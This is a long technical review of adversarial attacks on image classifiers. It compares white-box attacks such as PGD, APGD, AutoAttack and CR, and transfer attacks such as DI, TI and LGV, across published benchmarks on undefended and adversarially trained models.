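It doesn't hold on ImageNet, where BIM, from 2016, scored higher than the better of two untargeted APGD versions on all four models. Targeted APGD beat BIM on all four, but lost to it on one of the CIFAR-10 models, by 96.2% to 98.3%. So neither kind of APGD beat BIM on every model, but at least one of them did on each of the nine, and AutoAttack runs both.

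PGD didn't clearly improve on BIM either. In Foolbox, the only library for which the tables list both, BIM scored higher on all five CIFAR-10 models. Both attacks used the library's default settings, which may differ in more than the random start, so this doesn't show that random starts are harmful.

The most surprising results come from a CIFAR-10 model whose defence obscures its gradients. FGSM scored 51.8% on it, while the original version of FAB, which is five years newer, scored 0.8%. FAB scored between 95% and 99% on the other four models. It probably failed on this one because it uses gradients to estimate where the model's decision changes, and those gradients were unreliable. Every version of PGD scored at least 76% on the same model, so the FGSM warning would not have been obvious. PGD can outperform FGSM even when a model's gradients are unreliable.

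### The same attack in different libraries

Scores can differ more between versions of one attack than between generations of attacks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, five libraries' versions of PGD scored from 77.4% to 96.9% under L-infinity, while APGD's global score on CIFAR-10 was only about four points above PGD's. The version from ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) scored lowest of the five on the undefended model but best on the model that obscures its gradients.

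APGD varied even more. On ImageNet, the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0% under L-infinity and the original code scored 39.1%. The two use different losses by default, but Cinà and colleagues didn't test whether this alone explains the gap. It probably doesn't, because on CIFAR-10 the original code did slightly better than AdvLib's. ART's version of APGD scored 62.0% on one CIFAR-10 model where FGSM scored 84.1%, so an evaluator who replaced FGSM with that version would have had a weaker attack.

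TorchAttacks' APGD was the most extreme case. When AttackBench ran it on batches of images, it made one forward pass, never computed a gradient, and was counted as successful only on images the model already got wrong. Run on one image at a time, it matched the best versions at 98.5%. This may be because AttackBench needs a separate budget for each image in a batch, which only AdvLib supports for attacks of this type. An attack that changes nothing should score zero under the formula, but the tables give the batched version between 56.4% and 66.0%, so scores for attacks with very low success rates need caution.

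### An attack that beats AutoAttack

AutoAttack's main drawback is that it is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports that AutoAttack takes 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 GPU to evaluate the top two CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper proposes an alternative, the constraint relaxation (CR) attack, which is also derived from PGD.

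CR lets the search leave the permitted budget for a while. It first runs PGD to find out which wrong classes the model finds most plausible, and then aims at a few of them in turn, taking up to 150 steps for each. Its step size α halves every 30 steps. With a budget of 8, α is 4 for the first 30 steps, and the limit on the search changes as follows:

- For the first 10 steps, CR may move colour values by up to 12.
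- For the next 10, the limit is 8 again.
- For one step it drops to 4, which pulls the search back towards the original image.
- For the last 9 it returns to 8.

In the next 30 steps α is 2, so the limits are 10, 8, 6 and 8. After every step, CR copies the image, cuts the copy's changes back to the real budget and tests it. If the copy fools the model, CR stops. Letting the search exceed the real budget may help it get around a local optimum that would trap an ordinary search.

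Pan and colleagues tested CR on 105 models from RobustBench. CR had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of them: 54 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 13 of 15 for ImageNet. On average, it needed 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

The improvement in success rate is small. On half of the 30 most robust CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under CR was less than 0.1 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. The largest difference was 0.71 points. The relaxation also explains little of the time saved. Without it, CR still came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on all six models that Pan and colleagues tried. Much of the saving must come from other sources, such as leaving out Square, which alone used 3,873 forward passes per image on one model, compared with 104 for all of CR. CR also restarts only on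 images that it came close to breaking.

The paper gives figures for three of the ten exceptions. On one CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 61.56% and CR to 61.59%. On two ImageNet models, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.06 and 0.02 points, or about three images and one image out of 5,000. These gaps are small enough to be chance. The other seven exceptions, five for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100, all involve models in the less robust half for those datasets, and Pan and colleagues don't give the size of the gaps. A large gap in any of them would matter more than most of the 95 wins.

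Even on models where CR wins, AutoAttack may break images that CR misses. Pan and colleagues checked this on two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, using all 10,000 test images:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by both | 3,227 | 3,264 |
| Broken only by CR | 18 | 15 |
| Broken only by AutoAttack | 0 | 5 |
| Broken by neither | 6,755 | 6,716 |

On the first model, CR succeeds on every input where AutoAttack does, so dropping AutoAttack would leave the robustness estimate unchanged. On the second, robust accuracy is 67.21% under CR alone, 67.31% under AutoAttack alone, and 67.16% under both together. CR is the better attack on average but doesn't replace AutoAttack, although the 0.05-point error from using CR alone would be acceptable for most purposes.

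Some of these differences are due to chance. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack 100 times, with different random seeds, on the 18 images that only CR had broken in the first model. AutoAttack failed every time on 10 of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other 8. They report no such test for the five images that only AutoAttack broke, so a few more runs of CR might have broken those too. They describe CR as complementing AutoAttack more than completely outperforming it.

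The choice of models also favours CR, which depends entirely on gradients. All 105 models come from a leaderboard that restricts which defences it accepts, and adversarial training is the leading kind of defence in this field. AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients and is most worth running on models whose gradients are misleading.

### What RobustBench runs

In April 2025, RobustBench still used AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, also invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. They especially want these results where AutoAttack signals that its figure may be too high. Without them, they say, developers could fit new defences too closely to AutoAttack. Replacing AutoAttack with CR would not remove that risk, since developers could fit their defences to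 CR as well.

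## Do newer transfer attacks win when compared on equal terms?

As with white-box attacks, a newer transfer attack may beat an older one only because it used more computation, a different surrogate or a different number of steps. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks within each of their five categories under matched settings.

Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 all classified correctly. All four are convolutional networks, the long-standing design for image classifiers. The budget was 16/255, since transfer attacks normally need larger changes than white-box attacks. Some published attacks combine a new technique with older ones, so they reduced each of the 23 attacks to its core technique. An attack succeeded if the target misclassified the image, whether or not the surrogate did too.

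### Copies of the image

Input augmentation attacks transform the image at random before computing each gradient. The hope is that a change which still works after the image has moved or shrunk a little doesn't depend on the quirks of one surrogate. An attack can also transform the image several times at each step and average the gradients:

gᵢ = (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(Tₖ(xᵢ), y, f), for k = 1 to m

Here Tₖ is the k-th random transformation and m is the number of copies. If four copies give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 4 for one colour value, the average is 2, so an attack that uses all four raises the value. An attack with a single copy might get −1 and lower it. More copies give a steadier direction, but 20 copies take about 20 times as much computation per step as one.

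The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix averaged over several copies but compared their attacks with one-copy versions of DI and TI. Zhao and colleagues show what this can do to a comparison, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT (2021) | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI (2019) | 20 | 76.46% |

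VT appears to improve on DI by 3.24 points, or 162 of the 5,000 images, when VT uses 20 copies and DI uses one. Giving DI 20 copies as well raises its success rate by 11 points and puts it 7.84 points ahead of VT.

Unequal settings seem common in this literature. Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the earlier comparisons to be fair. None of the papers that introduced the 23 attacks included a statistical analysis, and none compared more than 11 attacks.

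### Does input diversity explain DI's lead?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to input diversity, meaning how much a transformation changes the model's input. They measured it as the change in the model's score for its top class, averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs. The table also lists success rates from a separate experiment that used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, five copies and 50 steps. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches.

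| Attack | Change in score | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 0.23 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI (2019) | 0.0017 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI (2020) | 0.00039 | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT (2021) | 0.000091 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix (2021) | −0.035 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI has the highest success rate on all four targets, as it did at a budget of 8/255. Its lead over VT on the vision transformer is only one point, which could be chance, because the standard deviations for attacks with random elements reached 1.3 points when Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments. The other gaps between DI and VT are larger.

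The diversity explanation fits the top and bottom of the table but not the middle. SI's score change is four times VT's, yet VT did better on every target. TI's score change is less than a hundredth of DI's, but its success rate on DenseNet-121 was only two points lower.

The measure is also doubtful because it keeps the sign of each change. A transformation that raised the score on half the images and lowered it by the same amount on the rest would average zero, however varied its effects. If the sign is ignored, Admix has the second-largest change and still does worst. Zhao and colleagues take Admix's negative value as evidence that blending in another picture weakens the original label, which may be right but is a different explanation from low diversity.

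They also conclude that spatial transformations, such as resizing and shifting, are better than other kinds. However, they tested each attack at only one transformation strength. DI enlarged the image by up to 10%, while TI shifted it by at most two pixels. The evidence that DI leads is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why it leads. A test that varied DI's range and kept everything else fixed would show whether diversity itself matters.

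### How many steps to run

An attack's rank can also depend on how many steps it runs. Zhao and colleagues plotted each attack's success rate on the target against the number of steps. The three momentum attacks, MI, NI and PI, reached their best results within 10 steps. Running them longer often lowered their success rate, probably because the later steps fit the image more closely to the surrogate in ways that don't help on the target. Iterative attacks in the other categories took longer to level off.

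Earlier studies gave every category the same small number of steps. This favours momentum attacks, which peak while the others are still improving. The number of steps can also affect rankings within a category. NI was ahead of the older MI only at the beginning, so it looks like an improvement only if the comparison stops early. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues used 10 steps for momentum attacks and 50 for the others.

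Choosing the best stopping point is harder for a real attacker, who can't see how success on the target changes with the number of steps. The best point also differs between targets, as the appendix to *LGV* (2022) shows. LGV is a surrogate refinement attack that continues training the surrogate and collects several versions during that training. Success with the original surrogate levelled off at around 50 steps on every target, but with LGV's surrogates it was already falling by then on two Inception models. The paper used 50 steps throughout, which favoured the older method over LGV.

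Running too few steps had an even larger effect on targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. The leading methods trained extra models for each target class, using additional data. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that simple attacks could do surprisingly well without the extra models or data. Researchers had missed this mainly because they stopped the attacks after a few steps. According to Gu and colleagues' summary of the work, even BIM becomes highly effective when combined with simple transfer techniques and run for long enough.

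*On Success and Simplicity* also proposes a simpler loss for these attacks:

L = −Z_t

Z_t is the surrogate's score for the target class before the model turns its scores into probabilities, and the attack minimises L. Cross-entropy can barely fall any further once the surrogate is nearly certain of the target class, but L keeps falling as Z_t rises, which probably helps the attack make use of extra steps.

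A later paper, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), reports success rates for this attack combined with MI, DI and TI. On one pair of models, the rate was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a harder pair, it rose from 3.1% to 10.9%. Comparing a new method with the 20-step version would therefore understate the older attack's success rate by more than half.

### Where later attacks did win

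Newer attacks beat older ones in several of the matched comparisons. The figures below again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, except for the generative attacks, whose generators were trained against the larger ResNet-152.

| Category | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | MI (2018) | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| | NI (2020) | 87.2% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 31.1% |
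| | PI (2021) | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| Feature disruption | AA (2019) | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| | FIA (2021) | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| | NAA (2022) | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| Generative modelling | GAP (2018) | 82.1% | 87.4% | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| | CDA (2019) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |
| | GAPF (2021) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% |
| | BIA (2022) | 97.1% | 97.8% | 88.2% | 50.3% |

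PI's win has the clearest explanation. PI and NI differ only in how many past gradients they use to look ahead. PI uses one, while NI uses all of them. Zhao and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 100, which covers every gradient in their longest runs, and the success rate fell as the number rose. PI also did better at targeted attacks, eventually averaging a 9.4% success rate while MI and NI stayed below 3%.

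Among feature disruption attacks, AA pulls the image's internal features towards those of a picture from another class, treating all features alike. FIA and NAA first estimate which features matter most to the classifier's decision and then disrupt those. They beat AA by a large margin, partly because AA is weak. On DenseNet-121, AA reached only 61.8%, while plain PGD reached 79.6%. ILA, from the same year as AA, reached 94.5% on DenseNet-121 but only 72.3% on Inception-v3, where FIA reached 88.4%. Focusing on important features therefore does seem to help. NAA, the newer of the two attacks that do this, was slightly behind FIA on all four targets.

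CDA (2019) and GAPF both improved on GAP by training the generator with a different loss. BIA came later and did worse than both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BIA loses information by compressing the feature maps that GAPF uses in full. But whether CDA beats BIA depends on the perturbation budget. CDA did better at 16/255, but at 8/255 its success rate on DenseNet-121 was 45.4%, compared with 72.3% for BIA, and BIA was ahead on the other three targets too.

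Attacks with the same budget can still differ in how visible their changes are. DI scored 0.176 and VT 0.200 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Lower scores mean less visible changes, so DI didn't win by making more visible ones. GAPF's changes were also less visible than GAP's, at 0.250 against 0.285. CDA's were more visible, at 0.337, so some of its improvement over GAP may come from making fuller use of the same budget.

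### TA-Bench

A second benchmark, TA-Bench, tested more attacks on more varied models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, implemented over 30 methods and used ten models, each as both surrogate and target, including modern convolutional networks and several vision transformers. They also used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but with a main budget of 8/255 and 100 steps for every iterative attack. They kept each target's usual resizing and cropping, which earlier studies often left out and which slightly weakens attacks. To keep computation equal, they had input augmentation attacks compute the gradient on only one transformed copy per step.

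TA-Bench reports the target models' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. This average was 91.58% under BIM from all ten surrogates.

Its results on VT support the finding about copies. VT computes 20 gradients per step, so Li and colleagues compared it with a simple baseline that added the same kind of noise and averaged the same number of gradients. The baseline was stronger, and the same happened with IR and TAIG, two other attacks that need a lot of computation. In all three cases, the benefit may have come mainly from the averaging rather than from the mechanism the original paper proposed.

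Reducing VT to its core technique probably didn't put it at a disadvantage in the comparison with DI. Zhao and colleagues describe VT as random noise plus averaging and don't mention the gradient-variance correction that gives it its name, so the simplification might have removed the part that made VT new. But Li and colleagues found that noise and averaging did better than VT itself.

Li and colleagues also searched for the best combination of input augmentations and momentum. The best one used DI, TI and PI, plus random noise and random removal of patches from the perturbation, and brought average accuracy down to 42.42%. Adding SI raised this to about 43% and adding Admix to about 44%, so the two later augmentations made the attack slightly weaker. They used default settings for every component, and they suggest that the combined transformation may have become too strong.

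The two benchmarks disagree about whether PI beats MI. When each momentum attack ran alone on TA-Bench, average accuracy was 87.64% under MI, 87.79% under NI and 87.64% under PI. Zhao and colleagues found that PI also beat MI at 8/255, by nine points on DenseNet-121, so TA-Bench's smaller budget probably isn't the reason. The disagreement may come from TA-Bench running these attacks for 100 steps, long past the peak that Zhao and colleagues observed, or from its more varied targets.

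The two studies also rank FIA and NAA differently. In Li and colleagues' TA-Bench, with BIM as the underlying attack, NAA was stronger from eight of the ten surrogates, and FIA was stronger from ResNet-50 and VGG-19. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, NAA was stronger from ResNet-50 too, leaving the targets with 30.41% accuracy, compared with 44.43% under FIA. Zhao and colleagues found FIA stronger with the same surrogate and budget. The two studies used different targets, and Li and colleagues chose the feature layer separately for each surrogate.

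Combining attacks can also change their ranking. Under BIM alone, FIA (80.07%) was much stronger than TAP (91.25%), a feature disruption attack from 2018. When Li and colleagues added each to their best combination, TAP (51.54%) was stronger than FIA (54.14%), though both made the combination weaker. Zhao and colleagues had reported that rankings within a category stayed largely the same after they added DI or MI, but they added only one technique at a time.

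Generative attacks also look weaker when compared with the combined attack. GAPF was again the best of them, leaving accuracy at 52.91%, and C-GSP, from 2022, was the worst at 80.21%. The combined attack lowered accuracy to 31.14% from the same surrogate. Generative attacks don't work in steps, so they can't simply adopt the techniques that make the combination strong. Comparing core techniques alone can therefore make generative attacks look better than they would beside the combined attacks people can actually build.

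TA-Bench contains a clear success for a new attack. MoreBayesian, a surrogate refinement attack from 2023, reduced accuracy to 27.09% when added to the best combination, compared with 31.82% for LGV and 35.70% for the combination alone. Li and colleagues created both TA-Bench and MoreBayesian, which is a reason for some caution, but MoreBayesian also ranked first among surrogate refinement attacks on 15 additional targets. With plain BIM, however, the 2021 attack RFA was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 47.49% compared with 63.40% for MoreBayesian.

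### Which version of the old attack?

A third comparison further supports DI but not TI. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models at 16/255 with 40 steps. Besides convolutional networks and vision transformers, they included spiking networks, whose units pass on signals in separate pulses, and dynamic networks, which examine an image in stages. Their version of VT, VMI, also includes MI's momentum.

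When attacks were crafted on ResNet-50, DI had a higher success rate than VMI on 14 of the 17 other models. More surprisingly, MI beat VMI on 16 of them, although VMI is MI with an additional technique. This casts doubt on whether VMI improves on MI, but the settings or the code could also explain the result.

TI did badly in the same tests. On DenseNet-121 its success rate was 41.16%, below PGD's 49.04%, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 96.9% for TI and 79.6% for PGD. The two studies may have run different versions of TI. Its original paper offers a shortcut that blurs the gradient instead of shifting the image many times. Zhao and colleagues list a range of random shifts among their settings, while Yu and colleagues describe TI as essentially a gradient-blurring method. Li and colleagues found that shifting worked better than blurring. If this explains the different results, a new attack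 could beat TI easily just because its designers ran the shortcut.

Yu and colleagues also found that some rankings depend on the kind of target. When the attacks were crafted on convolutional surrogates, IR did better than MI against other convolutional networks and vision transformers but worse against spiking and dynamic networks. An average over many targets hides such reversals and depends on how many models of each kind the benchmark includes.

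### Averages and newer attacks

All three comparisons rank attacks by averages and don't report which images each attack succeeded on. With 20 copies, DI failed on 1,177 of the 5,000 images in the ResNet-50 test. VT fooled the target on 3,431 images, but the published figures don't show whether these included any that DI missed. DI's higher success rate is good evidence that VT doesn't replace it, but not that VT is redundant.

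These comparisons include no attacks from after 2023, so they can't show whether a more recent one beats DI. Zhao and colleagues advise researchers to use the same settings for attacks in the same category and to plot success against the number of steps. For an input augmentation attack, that means giving DI as many copies as the new attack uses and running both until their success rates level off.

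## Does the ranking survive when the model is defended?

Most of the transfer results so far come from undefended models. Evaluators usually want to test a defended model, and the attacks that work best against undefended models may not work best against it.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. Nine are transfer attacks and four query the target. The first targets were two ResNet-50 models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, followed by nine defended models from RobustBench. All nine transfer attacks used the same ordinary surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2.

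### TI moves from near the bottom to the top

The table lists success rates on the two ResNet-50 models, ordered by the rate on the undefended one. UAP is optimized to find one perturbation that works on most images, Ghost randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections, and VNI combines VT with NI.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, five times the steps |
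|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (2022) | 99.66% | 15.16% | 16.39% |
| Admix (2021) | 98.28% | 14.24% | 15.02% |
| VNI (2021) | 96.94% | 13.21% | 14.98% |
| VMI (2021) | 94.79% | 12.74% | 14.82% |
| DI (2019) | 94.55% | 12.11% | 14.38% |
| Ghost (2020) | 94.40% | 11.27% | 13.39% |
| MI (2018) | 88.79% | 10.52% | 12.67% |
| TI (2019) | 83.53% | 15.61% | 18.69% |
| UAP (2017) | 70.87% | 9.93% | 10.02% |

TI has the second-lowest success rate on the undefended model and the highest on the defended one. An evaluator who had dropped it for Admix or LGV because of its result on the undefended model would have missed the best transfer attack for the defended one. The other eight attacks keep the same order in all three columns.

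These results use a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 of the study's main tests. At the normal number of steps, TI leads LGV by 0.45 points, or at most 23 images, and Djilani and colleagues report no spread for that lead. With more steps, the lead grows to 2.3 points. In a separate set of results at 16/255, TI had the highest success rate of ten transfer attacks on eight of the nine defended models, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. So the reversal looks real at this budget.

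This is less surprising because TI's designers intended it for defended models, as the title of their paper makes clear. Djilani and colleagues ran the version that blurs the gradient, which did badly on undefended targets in Yu and colleagues' tests. Djilani and colleagues' settings also add DI's random resizing to TI, so their figures are for the two techniques combined.

### Smaller gaps at 4/255

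At RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255, transfer attacks barely work on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The spread is the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Attack | Access to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square (2020) | Queries | 16.05% ± 0.21 |
| SignFlip (2020) | Queries | 4.29% ± 0.10 |
| TREMBA (2019) | Queries, helped by surrogates | 3.56% ± 0.06 |
| LGV (2022) | None | 2.92% ± 0.01 |
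| BASES (2022) | Queries, helped by surrogates | 2.83% ± 0.04 |
| TI (2019) | None | 2.81% ± 0.07 |
| Admix (2021) | None | 2.68% ± 0.13 |
| DI (2019) | None | 2.20% ± 0.10 |
| VMI (2021) | None | 1.89% ± 0.04 |
| MI (2018) | None | 1.68% ± 0.00 |

LGV leads TI by 0.11 points, which is more than the spread between seeds. But that spread doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images, which is about 0.24 points for each attack at a success rate near 3% on 5,000 images. Testing both attacks on the same images makes the estimate of their difference somewhat more precise, but LGV, TI and Admix are still too close to rank.

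*RobustBlack* lists a different rate for LGV, 1.33%, in another table, on what appears to be the same model at the same budget. That rate would put LGV second to last among the nine transfer attacks, and the paper doesn't explain why the tables differ. The evidence at 4/255 shows that transfer attacks lose nearly all their effectiveness against adversarial training, but it is too weak to show which is best.

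Square's lead is much larger, with success rates of 8.6% to 8.9% on the four largest adversarially trained models, where no other attack in the comparison exceeded 1.7%. Square doesn't use a surrogate, so it doesn't depend on the target resembling one. On the undefended ResNet-50, LGV reached 90.11% and BASES 81.08%. Djilani and colleagues give Square 79.04% there in their summary, though elsewhere they seem to report that figure for the 16/255 budget.

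However, the attacks did not have equal access. Square could send 1,000 queries per image, while BASES updated its surrogates' weights only 20 times and the transfer attacks received no feedback. TREMBA made about 4,000 model calls and still reached only 3.56%, so more queries don't guarantee success. None of these attacks comes close to the white-box AutoAttack, which succeeded on 43.84%.

### Why a defence can change the order

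A transfer attack works when the changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. For a small perturbation δ, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

rise ≈ Σⱼ δⱼ · gⱼ

where gⱼ is the target's gradient for colour value j. Suppose one attack raises two colour values by ε, while another raises the first and lowers the second. If the target's gradient is (2, −1), the first attack raises the loss by ε and the second by 3ε. If a defended target has the gradient (2, 1), the figures swap. Neither attack has changed, but the better one is now the worse one.

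Researchers who tune attacks on ordinary models favour changes that suit those models' gradients. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these attacks exploit weak spots that ordinary models share and that adversarial training has largely removed. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images, where 1 means the gradients point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. The gradients of defended targets were more similar to those of defended surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the defended target and surrogate had very different designs.

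TI lost its lead at 16/255 on only one defended model, where it ranked sixth of ten and VNI ranked first. This result fits the same account, because the model combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, so part of it resembles the ordinary surrogate. This model was the second most robust to AutoAttack in this selection, yet transfer attacks were often more successful on it than on models with weaker defences.

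TI may have succeeded because adversarially trained models respond less to fine detail. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured how much of each model's gradient consists of rapid variation between neighbouring pixels. On their scale, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.55 and an adversarially trained one 0.31. Blurring an ordinary surrogate's gradient may remove detail that a defended target would ignore. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

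### Attacking from a defended surrogate

If a mismatch between surrogate and target weakens an attack, a defended surrogate should help against a defended target. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with an adversarially trained one. The target was a defended Swin-L, a large vision transformer, and the perturbation budget was 4/255.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ordinary surrogate | Defended Swin-L, ordinary surrogate | Defended Swin-L, defended surrogate |
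|---|---|---|---|
| MI (2018) | 51.62% | 0.51% | 8.94% |
| DI (2019) | 65.95% | 0.88% | 8.72% |
| TI (2019) | 41.50% | 1.22% | 6.78% |
| VMI (2021) | 61.22% | 0.74% | 8.95% |
| Admix (2021) | 64.75% | 0.93% | 8.21% |
| LGV (2022) | 87.39% | 1.10% | 1.57% |
| BASES (2022) | 81.08% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

The choice of surrogate matters far more than the choice of transfer attack. MI from a defended surrogate succeeds about seven times as often as the best transfer attack from an ordinary one. Using a defended surrogate also changes the ranking again. TI falls below MI, so its advantage on defended targets seems to depend on using an ordinary surrogate. MI, the oldest attack in the table, now matches its extension, VMI.

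LGV gains almost nothing because its extra training, at a high learning rate, undoes the surrogate's defence. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of the retrained versions and measured a robust accuracy of 0%. The versions produced by Ghost, which alters the surrogate without retraining it, kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%.

BASES gains the most, but it had extra help. It attacks several surrogates at once and adjusts the weight given to each according to the target's outputs. For this test, the surrogates included a defended Swin-B, a smaller version of the target with the same kind of training. That similarity can't fully explain the gain, since BASES also reached 12.02% on a defended convolutional network, up from 1.16%.

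Every attack did worse against the undefended ResNet-50 when it used defended surrogates, by 35 points on average. MI fell from 51.62% to 15.96%. Using only defended surrogates would therefore understate how well transfer attacks work against an undefended model, at least at this budget.

A later study, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), reached a different result for undefended targets. It prepared 36 architectures, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version. Its transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again with both kinds of training, on 2,000 ImageNet images. The only attack was MIG, which averages gradients over copies of the image ranging in brightness from black to the original, then adds momentum. The table gives the targets' average accuracy at 16/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger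 attack.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target. The figures within a row are harder to compare because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without an attack. Awad and colleagues conclude that each published robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other models. They used only MIG in this test, so it can't show whether the ranking of attacks changes.

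The larger budget probably explains part of the disagreement with *RobustBlack*. In Jiang and Chen's experiments on undefended targets, MI at 16/255 succeeded 76.0% of the time when crafted on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 44.0% when crafted on an ordinary one. At 4/255, the figures were 34.9% and 32.5%. The adversarially trained surrogate was still slightly better at the smaller budget, so other differences, such as how strongly each surrogate was trained, must also matter.

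### DI can make an attack weaker

DI was the best of the five input augmentation attacks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on undefended models, and many later attacks include it. Jiang and Chen found that its benefit depends on how the surrogate was trained. They added DI to MI and transferred the adversarial examples to four undefended ImageNet models, with perturbations limited to 16/255. DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

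Jiang and Chen repeated the test with ten attacks published between 2018 and 2024, using Swin-B as the target. Adding DI helped nine of the ten attacks when they used the ordinary surrogate and harmed all ten when they used the adversarially trained one. These counts overstate the evidence, because the attacks share the same images and models and many are closely related. Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten attacks amount to four or five independent tests. On each surrogate, only four of the ten effects were clearly different from zero. The average effects were clearer, at +0.83 points for the ordinary surrogate and −3.92 for the adversarially trained one.

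DI can also change how attacks compare. SSA is a 2022 attack that varies the image's frequencies. From the adversarially trained surrogate, it was almost level with MI, at 41.8% against 42.2%. Adding DI to both lowered SSA to 26.2% but MI only to 40.5%. A comparison that used DI by default would have made SSA look much weaker than MI.

The two ResNet-50 surrogates might differ in more than the size of the perturbations used in training, so Jiang and Chen also tested six ResNet-50 models from a single earlier project, which differed only in that size. Each test used 500 images and three seeds.

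| Training budget | MI on Swin-B | MI with DI on Swin-B | Effect of DI on Swin-B | Effect of DI on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 | −9.7 |

Even very weak adversarial training removes DI's benefit. On Swin-B, DI already hurts at 0.5/255, while on ViT-B its effects at 0.5/255 and 1/255 are too small to distinguish from zero. The strongest surrogate in the table is a lightly adversarially trained one. MI succeeded twice as often from the 0.5/255 model as from the ordinary model or the 8/255 one.

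Jiang and Chen explain DI's effect as a trade between noise and distortion. They treat the surrogate's gradient as a useful signal plus random noise, with ρ as the ratio of signal to noise. The alignment between the attack's direction and the signal is then

without DI: √(ρ / (1 + ρ))

with DI: c / √(1 + k/ρ)

Here c is how closely the signal keeps its direction after resizing, with 1 meaning no change, and k is the noise that remains after averaging, relative to the remaining signal. With c = 0.95 and k = 0.07, close to the values in the simulation, DI raises the alignment of a noisy gradient (ρ = 1) from 0.71 to 0.92. It lowers the alignment of a clean gradient (ρ = 50) from 0.99 to 0.95, because there is little noise to remove and resizing still distorts the signal.

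Measurements on real models support the general idea. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the average of 20 DI gradients had about 6% of the variance of a single plain gradient, but on the adversarially trained one it had 38% more variance than a single plain gradient. DI moved the gradient by about the same amount on both models. Resizing the image also harmed adversarially trained surrogates about four times as much as shifting it did.

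The theory doesn't predict individual cases well. When Jiang and Chen used it to forecast DI's effect on seven new surrogates, it was right about two. By the same theory, DI should help on the model trained at 8/255, because that model's gradient is as noisy as an ordinary model's, but DI made the attack 6.6 points weaker on Swin-B.

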